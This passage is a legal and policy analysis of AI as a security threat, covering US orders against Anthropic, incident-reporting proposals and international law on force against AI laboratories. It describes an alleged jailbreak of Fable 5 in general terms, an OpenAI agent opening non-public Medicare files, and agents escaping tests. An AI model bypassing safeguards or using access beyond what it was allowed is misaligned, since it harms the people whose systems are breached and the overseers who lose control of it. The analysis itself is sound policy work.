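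The clearest danger to lives may come from deceiving a few officials. In July 2026 Google briefly released a tool that let people make fake satellite images, and within a day people were sharing fake pictures of fires at Iran's main oil terminal. A similar image of a missile base preparing to fire could affect a decision during a crisis. Respondents in the practitioner survey ranked fabricated intelligence among the most serious AI threats to information. Governments can reduce this danger without restricting public debate, for example by checking images against those from their own satellites before they act.

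### A rival's military advantage

Little direct evidence supports the idea of a sudden wonder weapon. Astra's hacking abilities are a step in that direction, but no public test has come close to Mitre's example of a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate. The American lead in AI models also looks fairly small. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

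A slower change in military strength is more plausible. Mitre thinks that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it, and a paper on international security published by OpenAI says that broad technological advances and long-term economic changes have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. If so, economic strength matters to security, as the broad view holds, but officials should still watch how armies use AI, not only which company has the best model. In one reported case, Russia gave China combat data from Ukraine in return for AI. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone already in use has benefited from the exchange.

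A state's own AI could also endanger it. In the nuclear part of the survey, which 42 people answered, 62 percent ranked mistaken or ambiguous AI warnings among their top three risks, and the same share named officials' tendency to trust a machine under time pressure. Respondents most feared an accidental nuclear war. A government that rushed AI into its early-warning system for fear of falling behind might therefore make itself less safe.

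### Unemployment

AI's effects on employment have begun to appear in the statistics, but they are far from a national emergency. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but did not find that AI had displaced workers across the economy. The gap is serious for the young people affected, but it falls far short of the 10–20 percent unemployment that Dario Amodei forecast.

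If such a rise happened within a year or two, it could meet Ullman's test of a sudden, severe fall in living standards. But no hostile actor would be behind it, and a government could respond with unemployment benefits, retraining and taxes, without needing spies, soldiers or secret orders.

### The harms under the four views

The table combines this evidence with the four views of security. "Counts" means that the harm would be a security threat if it happened on a large scale, not that it would justify coercion or force. The last column lists the measures that people who prefer ordinary law would try first.

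| Harm | Evidence in late 2026 | Narrow view | Broad view | Humanity's survival | Ordinary law first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Strong for help with computer work; weak for novices in the laboratory | Counts | Counts | Counts only if it could endanger humanity | Licensing of models, DNA screening |
| Cyberattacks on essential services | Strong for hacking ability; weak for mass deaths | Counts | Counts | Usually too limited | Security standards, repairs, prosecution |
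| Loss of control | Strong for escapes from tests; weak for extinction | Borderline, since nobody intends the harm | Counts if the damage is fast and severe | Counts; the central concern | Licensing, inspections, incident reports |
| Mass persuasion | Strong in experiments; weak for elections | Counts if a foreign state runs a covert campaign | Counts if it threatens democratic institutions | Does not count | Election law, exposure of fake accounts |
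| A rival's military advantage | Moderate for gradual change; weak for a wonder weapon | Counts if it threatens territory or independence | Counts, often together with economic leadership | Does not count by itself, but racing adds to the danger | Normal defence planning under legislative oversight |
| Unemployment | Some effect on young workers; no widespread job losses | Does not count | Counts if sudden and severe | Does not count | Benefits, retraining, taxes |

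## Coercion at home: orders against AI companies and emergency powers

Officials who decide that an AI system threatens national security can act long before anyone outside the government has checked their judgement. In the first half of 2026, the US government twice used security powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Australia's government faced an actual intrusion by an AI agent but did not treat it as an attack. The three cases can be compared by what harm officials alleged, what evidence they disclosed, which law they relied on, whether the measure suited the harm, who could review it, and how the case ended.

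### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block access to its strongest hacking abilities. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

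Lutnick did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios reported that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). A bypass that opened the model's full abilities could let a user find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

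Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which works only in a specific situation. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws, and the company said other public models could find them too. No tester had yet found a universal bypass, which would open a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic thought somebody probably would in time. Anthropic was losing business when it gave this account, but outsiders could not judge who was right because the government did not publish the letter or its evidence at the time.

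Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular buyers in China. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The department can place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and it can require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

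Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers who use software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, are not receiving an export. The same doubt applies to its November rule on remote access to chips.

The order was better suited to stopping foreign spies than to stopping people from bypassing the safeguards. An American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal can, but the order did not require Anthropic to cut off American users. A British hospital's security team lost a tool for finding flaws in its own network, and some of the employees Lutnick excluded might have helped repair the safeguards. He could instead have barred users in China and Russia, or given Anthropic a few days to block the bypass.

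Still, a sudden shutdown is defensible if officials believed that anyone could now use Mythos's full hacking abilities, because access is easy to restore and a successful attack may be hard to reverse. Anthropic had argued that Mythos was too dangerous for a broad release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought the company had written the government's legal case for it. Girnus has a point, but a company's general warning about a model is not evidence that a particular bypass works. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found the policy absurd because the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China.

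Courts have little say over export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. But courts take time, and the order lasted only 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the order's restrictions on Mythos 5. He withdrew the whole order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. A government can therefore shut down a major product for weeks and lift the order before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

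### The Pentagon and the supply-chain label

The earlier case began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do when they wrote surveillance law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier could have a veto over the armed forces.

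Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
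|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the designation on social media |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives letters under two different statutes |
| March 9 | Anthropic challenges the designations in California and Washington |
| March 26 | The California court provisionally blocks one designation |
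| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | The government opposes a rehearing |

Hegseth publicly announced the designation on February 27, but it took legal form on March 3. Just Security dates it to February and Arab News to March. The appeals judges use March 3 in their order, which is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

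The typical supply-chain risk is a product that somebody has tampered with, such as a router with a backdoor for foreign spies. The first statute Hegseth used, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to a person who may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Much of the litigation concerned whether a company that openly restricts how its product is used fits either description.

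The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memorandum is dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the formal determination on March 19, ten days after it went to court.

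The technical part of this case proved weak. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what military users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic. Yet on March 4, a day after the determination, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

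Lin also saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic as essential under one law and as a danger under another. This point is weaker than it looks, because a supplier can be both. An army that depends on one company's software has more reason to worry about that company's reliability.

The measure was much broader than the security concern behind it. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems, but only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's post forbade everyone who does business with the military to conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The record contains no sign that officials considered milder steps. An obvious one was to switch suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with.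 Hegseth also let Claude stay in use for up to six months, which fits poorly with the suspicion that Anthropic might commit sabotage.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also held that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252.

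The appeals court, which dealt only with the second statute, reached the opposite result. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a defence system that relied on Claude might fail when soldiers needed it, because Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model and it had refused tasks from government users. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

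The majority also held that the law does not require malice by Anthropic, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, noting that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. In April the same court had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

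Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling would also cover a transport company that refuses to send unprotected drivers into a war zone.

The two courts could disagree about the definition because they were reading different statutes. Their rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, since both courts looked at largely the same events and reached opposite conclusions about the motive. Katsas identified a legitimate military concern, that commanders need to know what their software will refuse to do. But that concern justifies testing the model or choosing a different one, and does little to explain a label designed for saboteurs. The Pentagon was also a poor judge of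 whether the label was justified, since it was the customer trying to change the contract.

Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the FASCSA designation remains in force and can require defence contractors to report that they use Claude in their government work, or to remove it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The government opposed a rehearing in its November filing and argued that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

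### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The American officials were acting on predictions, but in this case an AI system had already done something wrong. The Australian government still responded with an inquiry and did not treat the incident as an attack.

That was probably the right choice. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorized access only if they intend to gain access and know they have no permission. Investigators therefore had to find out what instructions the agent had, whether anyone at OpenAI could have foreseen its behaviour, and whether the portal's settings had left the files exposed. Banning OpenAI's models would not have helped them establish any of this. Opening files is also much less serious than changing them or cutting off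 payments to doctors.

Australia has stronger powers for worse cases. Since 2021 ministers have been able to order a company to act during a cyber incident that affects critical infrastructure. The incident must seriously threaten the country's stability, defence or security, and the company must be unwilling or unable to deal with it. The order must also be proportionate and technically feasible. If an agent were deleting health records across the country while its developer refused to intervene, those conditions might well be met, and officials could stop the damage first and investigate afterwards. If a foreign intelligence service had directed the agent, Australia would also have an attacker to respond to.

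### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the defence secretary's designation of the company as a security risk.

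The accord avoids several faults of the two American orders. It applies the same terms to all the signatories, and the government did not have to accuse anyone or rely on secret evidence. But it cannot stop a company that refuses to cooperate, and it may be less voluntary than it looks. Executives had watched the government shut down a competitor's best models in June, so they had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Such pressure might improve compliance, but a company that gives way to an unspoken threat has no order to challenge in court.

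### Compulsory incident reports

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a permanent legal system that would come between voluntary promises and one-off orders. He models it on the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and divides it into three phases.

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, a company writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that document.
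2. **Rapid response.** The company must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If necessary, the agency coordinates efforts to contain the harm.
3. **Stronger defences.** The agency investigates the cause, with access to documents and to the model. It can then require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no hacking experience attack the power grid, then discovers that the model is coaching such a person to intercept messages at a substation. The company would have to report this even if no one lost power. Nuclear operators already report safety failures that have not caused an accident. In 2024 an American plant reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown.

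This definition gives staff a clearer test than whether an event could plausibly lead to disaster. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that claims little has little to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require certain broad claims. His regime covers only models that are already public, so it would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. He notes that companies could write similar documents for models they use internally, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to require them.

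Under such a system, the alleged bypass of Fable 5 would have counted as an incident if it weakened a claim about the model's safeguards. The agency could have tested the technique itself, on Fable 5 and on competing models, before deciding what each company had to repair. Ortega says less about what officials may do in the first hours of an incident. He mentions that the agency could invoke other emergency powers but sets no limits on them.

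### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed such limits in October 2026. It was mainly concerned with state governors' emergency powers. Legislators often wrote the laws granting these powers with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but many of the laws let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer private property after almost any "man-made" disaster.

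Cato wants emergency declarations to require an objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved that AI has disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would an AI company's internal warning that nobody outside had examined. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even an approved declaration would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list in advance which powers apply to AI incidents, leaving out the most sweeping ones. American states made similar changes after the COVID-19 pandemic. Pennsylvania's voters, for instance, limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

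A 14-day limit would have ended the Fable and Mythos order on June 26 unless Congress had voted to keep it. Under federal emergency law, by contrast, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end one only by passing a resolution that the president can veto.

The rule on internal warnings may be too strict for AI. A developer is often the first to learn that its agents have escaped, and independent experts might need days to confirm it. The company's warning could justify a short order to isolate the system, but officials would need an independent finding to extend it. Cato itself accepts that governors must be free to act in the first hours of a real crisis.

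### War powers over AI laboratories

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in 2023, makes the more sweeping argument that the president needs no new law. It cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI had a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and argues that on that basis the president could use his war powers to place government-paid directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would report regularly on the risks. The arrangement would end after a year unless the president renewed it.

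The chief obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The New Republic replies that steel was never a threat to the state's existence, and that the directors would gather intelligence and leave the companies in private hands. The second point has some force, since reading a company's documents is less intrusive than taking over its factories. The first does not answer the ruling, because a product's danger does not give the president a power that Congress has not granted. The Court took a similar approach in its 2026 tariff ruling.

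The New Republic goes further and suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Abraham Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Taney in 1861 over detention without trial. Lincoln faced an armed rebellion that everyone could see. A president who cites a 5 percent estimate would alone decide whether the emergency was real, and could use the same reasoning against a company he merely disliked. The proposal for government directors is more modest and deserves consideration, but Congress could create those posts through ordinary legislation.

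### Speed and secrecy, or public findings

The case for speed is strongest when harm spreads faster than a court can meet. If a bypass really let people use a public model for expert-level hacking, criminals could exploit it during a week of hearings. Secrecy can also be necessary, because a public order that described the technique would teach it to anyone who read it, and disclosing evidence from a spy inside a foreign hacking group could expose the spy.

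These arguments justify withholding the method or the source, but rarely the reason for an order. Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could have published the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Publishing this would not require giving attackers instructions. Anthropic described the alleged bypass in general terms on the evening it received the letter.

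Public findings can also make people safer. If the technique worked on other companies' models, as Anthropic claimed, a private letter to one developer left the others exposed. Hospitals and power companies might have wanted to check whether anyone had already used the technique against them. Public findings also help officials show that they are not retaliating against a company. After the Pentagon dispute, some observers suspected that the June order was another punishment for Anthropic, and the government could not easily refute them while it kept its evidence private.

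The Pentagon had less need to hurry. It had been negotiating since the autumn, and newspapers had covered the dispute for weeks. The war with Iran made reliable software more urgent, but a phase-out of up to six months left time for a hearing. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, as the federal court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance already does. Since 2015, that court has also had a panel of outside lawyers who can argue against the government's position.

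A workable law could let officials suspend a model for a few days on their own authority if they gave the company written reasons. To extend the suspension, they would need a published finding from experts who neither buy from the company nor compete with it, and a judge could review any secret evidence. In June 2026, those experts could have tested the bypass on Fable 5 and its competitors over the first weekend. If the bypass unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, the government would have had a strong case for keeping Fable offline until Anthropic repaired it. If the bypass yielded only a few minor flaws that were already known, Anthropic's customers could have had the model back within days.

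## When international law permits force against an AI threat

A government can order a company on its own territory to switch off a model, but it has no such authority over a laboratory abroad. If persuasion and economic pressure fail, it might consider sabotage or a military strike. The rules on using force come mainly from the UN Charter of 1945 and from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

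### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. "Force" means armed force, so a country that refuses to sell chips to another does not break the rule. The rule also applies only to states, so a company that hacks a foreign ministry on its own initiative breaks other laws but not Article 2(4).

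A state may use force on another state's territory if the other state consents. Without consent, it needs either the Security Council's authorization or a claim of self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and other states may help the victim. Any state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately.

An armed attack is more serious than an ordinary use of force. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, made this distinction in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had supplied weapons to rebels fighting Nicaragua's government and mined the country's harbours. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of arming. The Court held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, and that gravity depends on scale and effects. It found that sending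 weapons to foreign rebels was not an armed attack.

The United States maintains that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right to self-defence. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) surveyed governments' positions on the law of resorting to force and found no other state that publicly applies this view to cyber operations.

Force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if the state cannot effectively prevent or stop the attack without force, and proportionate only if the state uses no more force than it needs to do so. The state may use different means from the attacker, so it can answer a deadly cyberattack with missiles. But if the attack is over and no more are coming, a missile strike a month later would be an unlawful reprisal.

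States also have responses that do not involve force:

| Response | What a state may do | When it may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats | At any time |
| Countermeasures | Suspend an obligation it owes to another state, to make that state obey the law | After the other state has broken international law |
| Plea of necessity | Break an obligation to protect an essential interest | When the danger is grave and imminent and nothing else would work, even if no state has done wrong |

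### Imminence and the Osirak strike

In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His test became the classic standard for using force against an attack that has not yet begun.

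Lawyers disagree about how to apply this standard. On the traditional reading, the attack must be close in time. Others would let a state act once an enemy has committed itself to an attack, if waiting would lose the state its last chance to defend itself. In the *Tallinn Manual*, the leading guide to the law on cyber operations, most of the experts preferred the second reading because a cyberattack can come without visible preparation. They did not think it was enough for a state to acquire the ability to attack later. France, Brazil and Germany have also warned that self-defence does not cover merely possible attacks.

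The main precedent on preventive force is Israel's air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. Israel argued that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons and that the reactor would soon begin to operate. Bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so Israel claimed this was its last chance to strike safely. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had access to the site.

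Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council found that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, said the United States voted in favour only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Supporters of preventive force can therefore argue that the same judgment would not apply to a state with no peaceful options left.

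States have used force on doubtful grounds since then. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns that recent American practice is creating a norm that China, Russia and India could also use. But a violation does not automatically change the law. The Court explained in *Nicaragua* that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it.

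### The Security Council's wider power

The Security Council can find under Article 39 that a situation is a threat to the peace even if no armed attack has occurred. It can then order measures such as trade embargoes and the interruption of communications, or authorize military action if it considers those measures inadequate.

The UN Security Council can also treat a danger with no enemy behind it as a threat to international peace and security. In September 2014, when Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people in West Africa, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which described the extent of the outbreak as such a threat. An AI system spreading out of control could meet the same description, and the resolution would be a good precedent for saying so. It is a weak precedent for bombing a data centre, because it asked states to send medical help and lift travel restrictions and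 did not authorize force.

The larger obstacle is the veto. A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. China and the United States, where the leading AI companies are based, could therefore each block action against themselves.

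### Cyber operations and private actors

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) classifies a cyber operation as an armed attack if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional armed attack. The manual, which a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia organized, has no binding force, but many governments have adopted its approach.

Governments agree that an operation that kills many people or causes widespread physical destruction counts as an armed attack. New Zealand would include one that disabled the cooling of a nuclear reactor and caused serious damage and loss of life. Singapore would include one that caused a long failure of essential infrastructure. France accepts that considerable economic damage can be enough, but the Netherlands notes that there is no consensus on attacks that cause no deaths or physical damage. A state may also combine the effects of several smaller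 attacks if the same attacker, or attackers working together, carried them out.

The rules of attribution, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, determine whether the attack is a state's act. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. It is responsible for a private group's conduct only if the group acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. General support is not enough to make a state responsible. In *Nicaragua*, the Court found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the rebels, but did not hold it responsible for all their abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they occurred.

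### A state's AI cyberattack kills people

Suppose an intelligence service uses an AI agent to shut down a neighbour's power grid in January, and 400 people die in hospitals and unheated homes. The service is a state organ, so the state is responsible for what it does, and almost any government would regard an operation that killed so many people as an armed attack. The use of AI does not change this, because the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the UN Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. If the attack is continuing or about to resume, the victim may respond with necessary and proportionate force.

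The victim must also prove who was responsible. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship, but in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003) the Court found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible. A cyberattacker can hide by routing an attack through computers in several countries, so a government may know it has suffered an armed attack well before it can lawfully strike anyone.

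Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can break Article 2(4) by accident. For example, the agent might have been ordered to disable one military radio network and then spread by mistake to hospitals in a third country. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that most scholars think a breach requires intent to use force. Those who examine the point more closely usually require hostile intent against the particular state that suffers the harm. On that view, the third country could not invoke Article 2(4).

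Buchan rejects the requirement of intent and would hold the attacking state responsible for the forcible effects it causes. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) similarly describes the law as moving towards effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. This approach suits AI better, because otherwise a state could avoid responsibility by using systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. But it could give a victim a pretext to retaliate for an accident. Necessity offers some protection, since the third country has no need to fire missiles if the attacker has shut down the agent and its effects have ended.

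When the law does not permit force, the victim can demand compensation, impose sanctions or take countermeasures, such as freezing the attacking government's assets until the attacks stop. These would also be the main remedies if the blackout had lasted an hour and hurt nobody.

### A company's agent breaks into a government system

An agent like the one that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal might copy documents from a foreign ministry without orders from anyone. Unless a government directed or adopted the agent's actions, they are not acts of a state, so Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not apply. The actions are not attributable to a government merely because the company behind the agent pays it taxes or sells it software.

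Even if a government had ordered the break-in, copying documents would not be a use of force. Buchan argues that merely placing software capable of an attack in another state's network isn't a use of force either, however large the intrusion, although it may be an unlawful threat. The victim therefore has no right to respond with military force.

The duties of the company's home government are less certain. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The *Tallinn Manual* applies this duty to cyber operations, but Britain and Israel, among others, doubt that states have accepted such a rule for cyberspace. If the duty exists and the home government ignores a warning about the agent, the victim state may take countermeasures against that government.

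In any case, the victim can block the agent's traffic, open a criminal investigation, sue the company or ask its government for help. If the home government endorsed the intrusion and kept it going, the break-in would become an act of that state. The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning in 1980, when it held Iran responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. Militants had seized the embassy without proven state orders, but Iran's leaders then approved of the occupation and kept the hostages. Even with a government's endorsement, copying files would still not be an armed attack.

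### A rival state is close to superintelligence

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory expects to build a superintelligence within three months. Training a model does not injure anyone or damage anything abroad, so it is not an armed attack, and no general rule of international law forbids it. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) criticizes the rules on force for focusing on how wars begin and are fought while neglecting states' military preparations in peacetime.

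Much recent legal writing on AI and force is about how states use AI. International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), for example, includes articles on AI's role in deciding whether self-defence is necessary and proportionate. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen address force against AI development more directly in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence. They wrote in 2024 about competition for military and economic advantage, so supporters of a strike can reply that superintelligence is a much graver danger.

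MIRI makes that argument in *Article XII* (If Anyone Builds It), the online version of its draft treaty article on force. It cites Article 51 and concludes that, because of the scale and speed of the threat, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" to prevent a superintelligence from being built. Most of these actions would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. The best argument for them is that Webster's standard assumes a state can see an attack coming in time to stop it, whereas a superintelligence might conceal its aims until nobody could stop it. The last chance to act might therefore come during training.

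Some scholarship supports a more flexible idea of imminence. *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (O'Meara, 2022) examines the view that imminence depends on several features of the situation as well as timing. A well-known list of these features by Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, includes the probability of an attack, its likely scale and whether the victim will have another chance to act. According to a passage from that list in Justice, a state need not know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take, if it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one.

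*Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (Grimal and Pollard, 2022) would allow force against some grave threats that are not imminent. However, the proposal concerns AI systems that authorize self-defence and is not intended as a rule against building AI.

The flexible approach helps most if the rival plans to use its superintelligence as a weapon. If American officials had strong evidence that Chinese leaders had decided to use a superintelligence to disable the United States' nuclear forces, they could make the ordinary argument that this was their last window of opportunity to act. If they instead fear that the laboratory will lose control of it, nobody has decided to attack. Bethlehem's factors help to judge whether an attack is close enough to justify force, but they do not make a possible accident count as an attack. To justify a strike in that case, lawyers would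 have to stop requiring an attacker as well as relax the requirement of imminence.

A looser rule would also apply to both sides. If the United States could bomb a Chinese laboratory because it might build a superintelligence, China could bomb an American one, and each would have a reason to strike first. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that an American think tank had discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres. The newspaper's editors called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". They also warned that any country could label another's supercomputers a strategic threat, which is a sound objection to a looser rule, although an editorial is not an official legal position.

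Threatening a strike can itself be illegal. Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as its use, and the Court said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* suggests that the major powers should state clearly that they will treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their lives and are ready to act in self-defence. They may promise to defend themselves lawfully, but they may not threaten to bomb a data centre if bombing it would be illegal.

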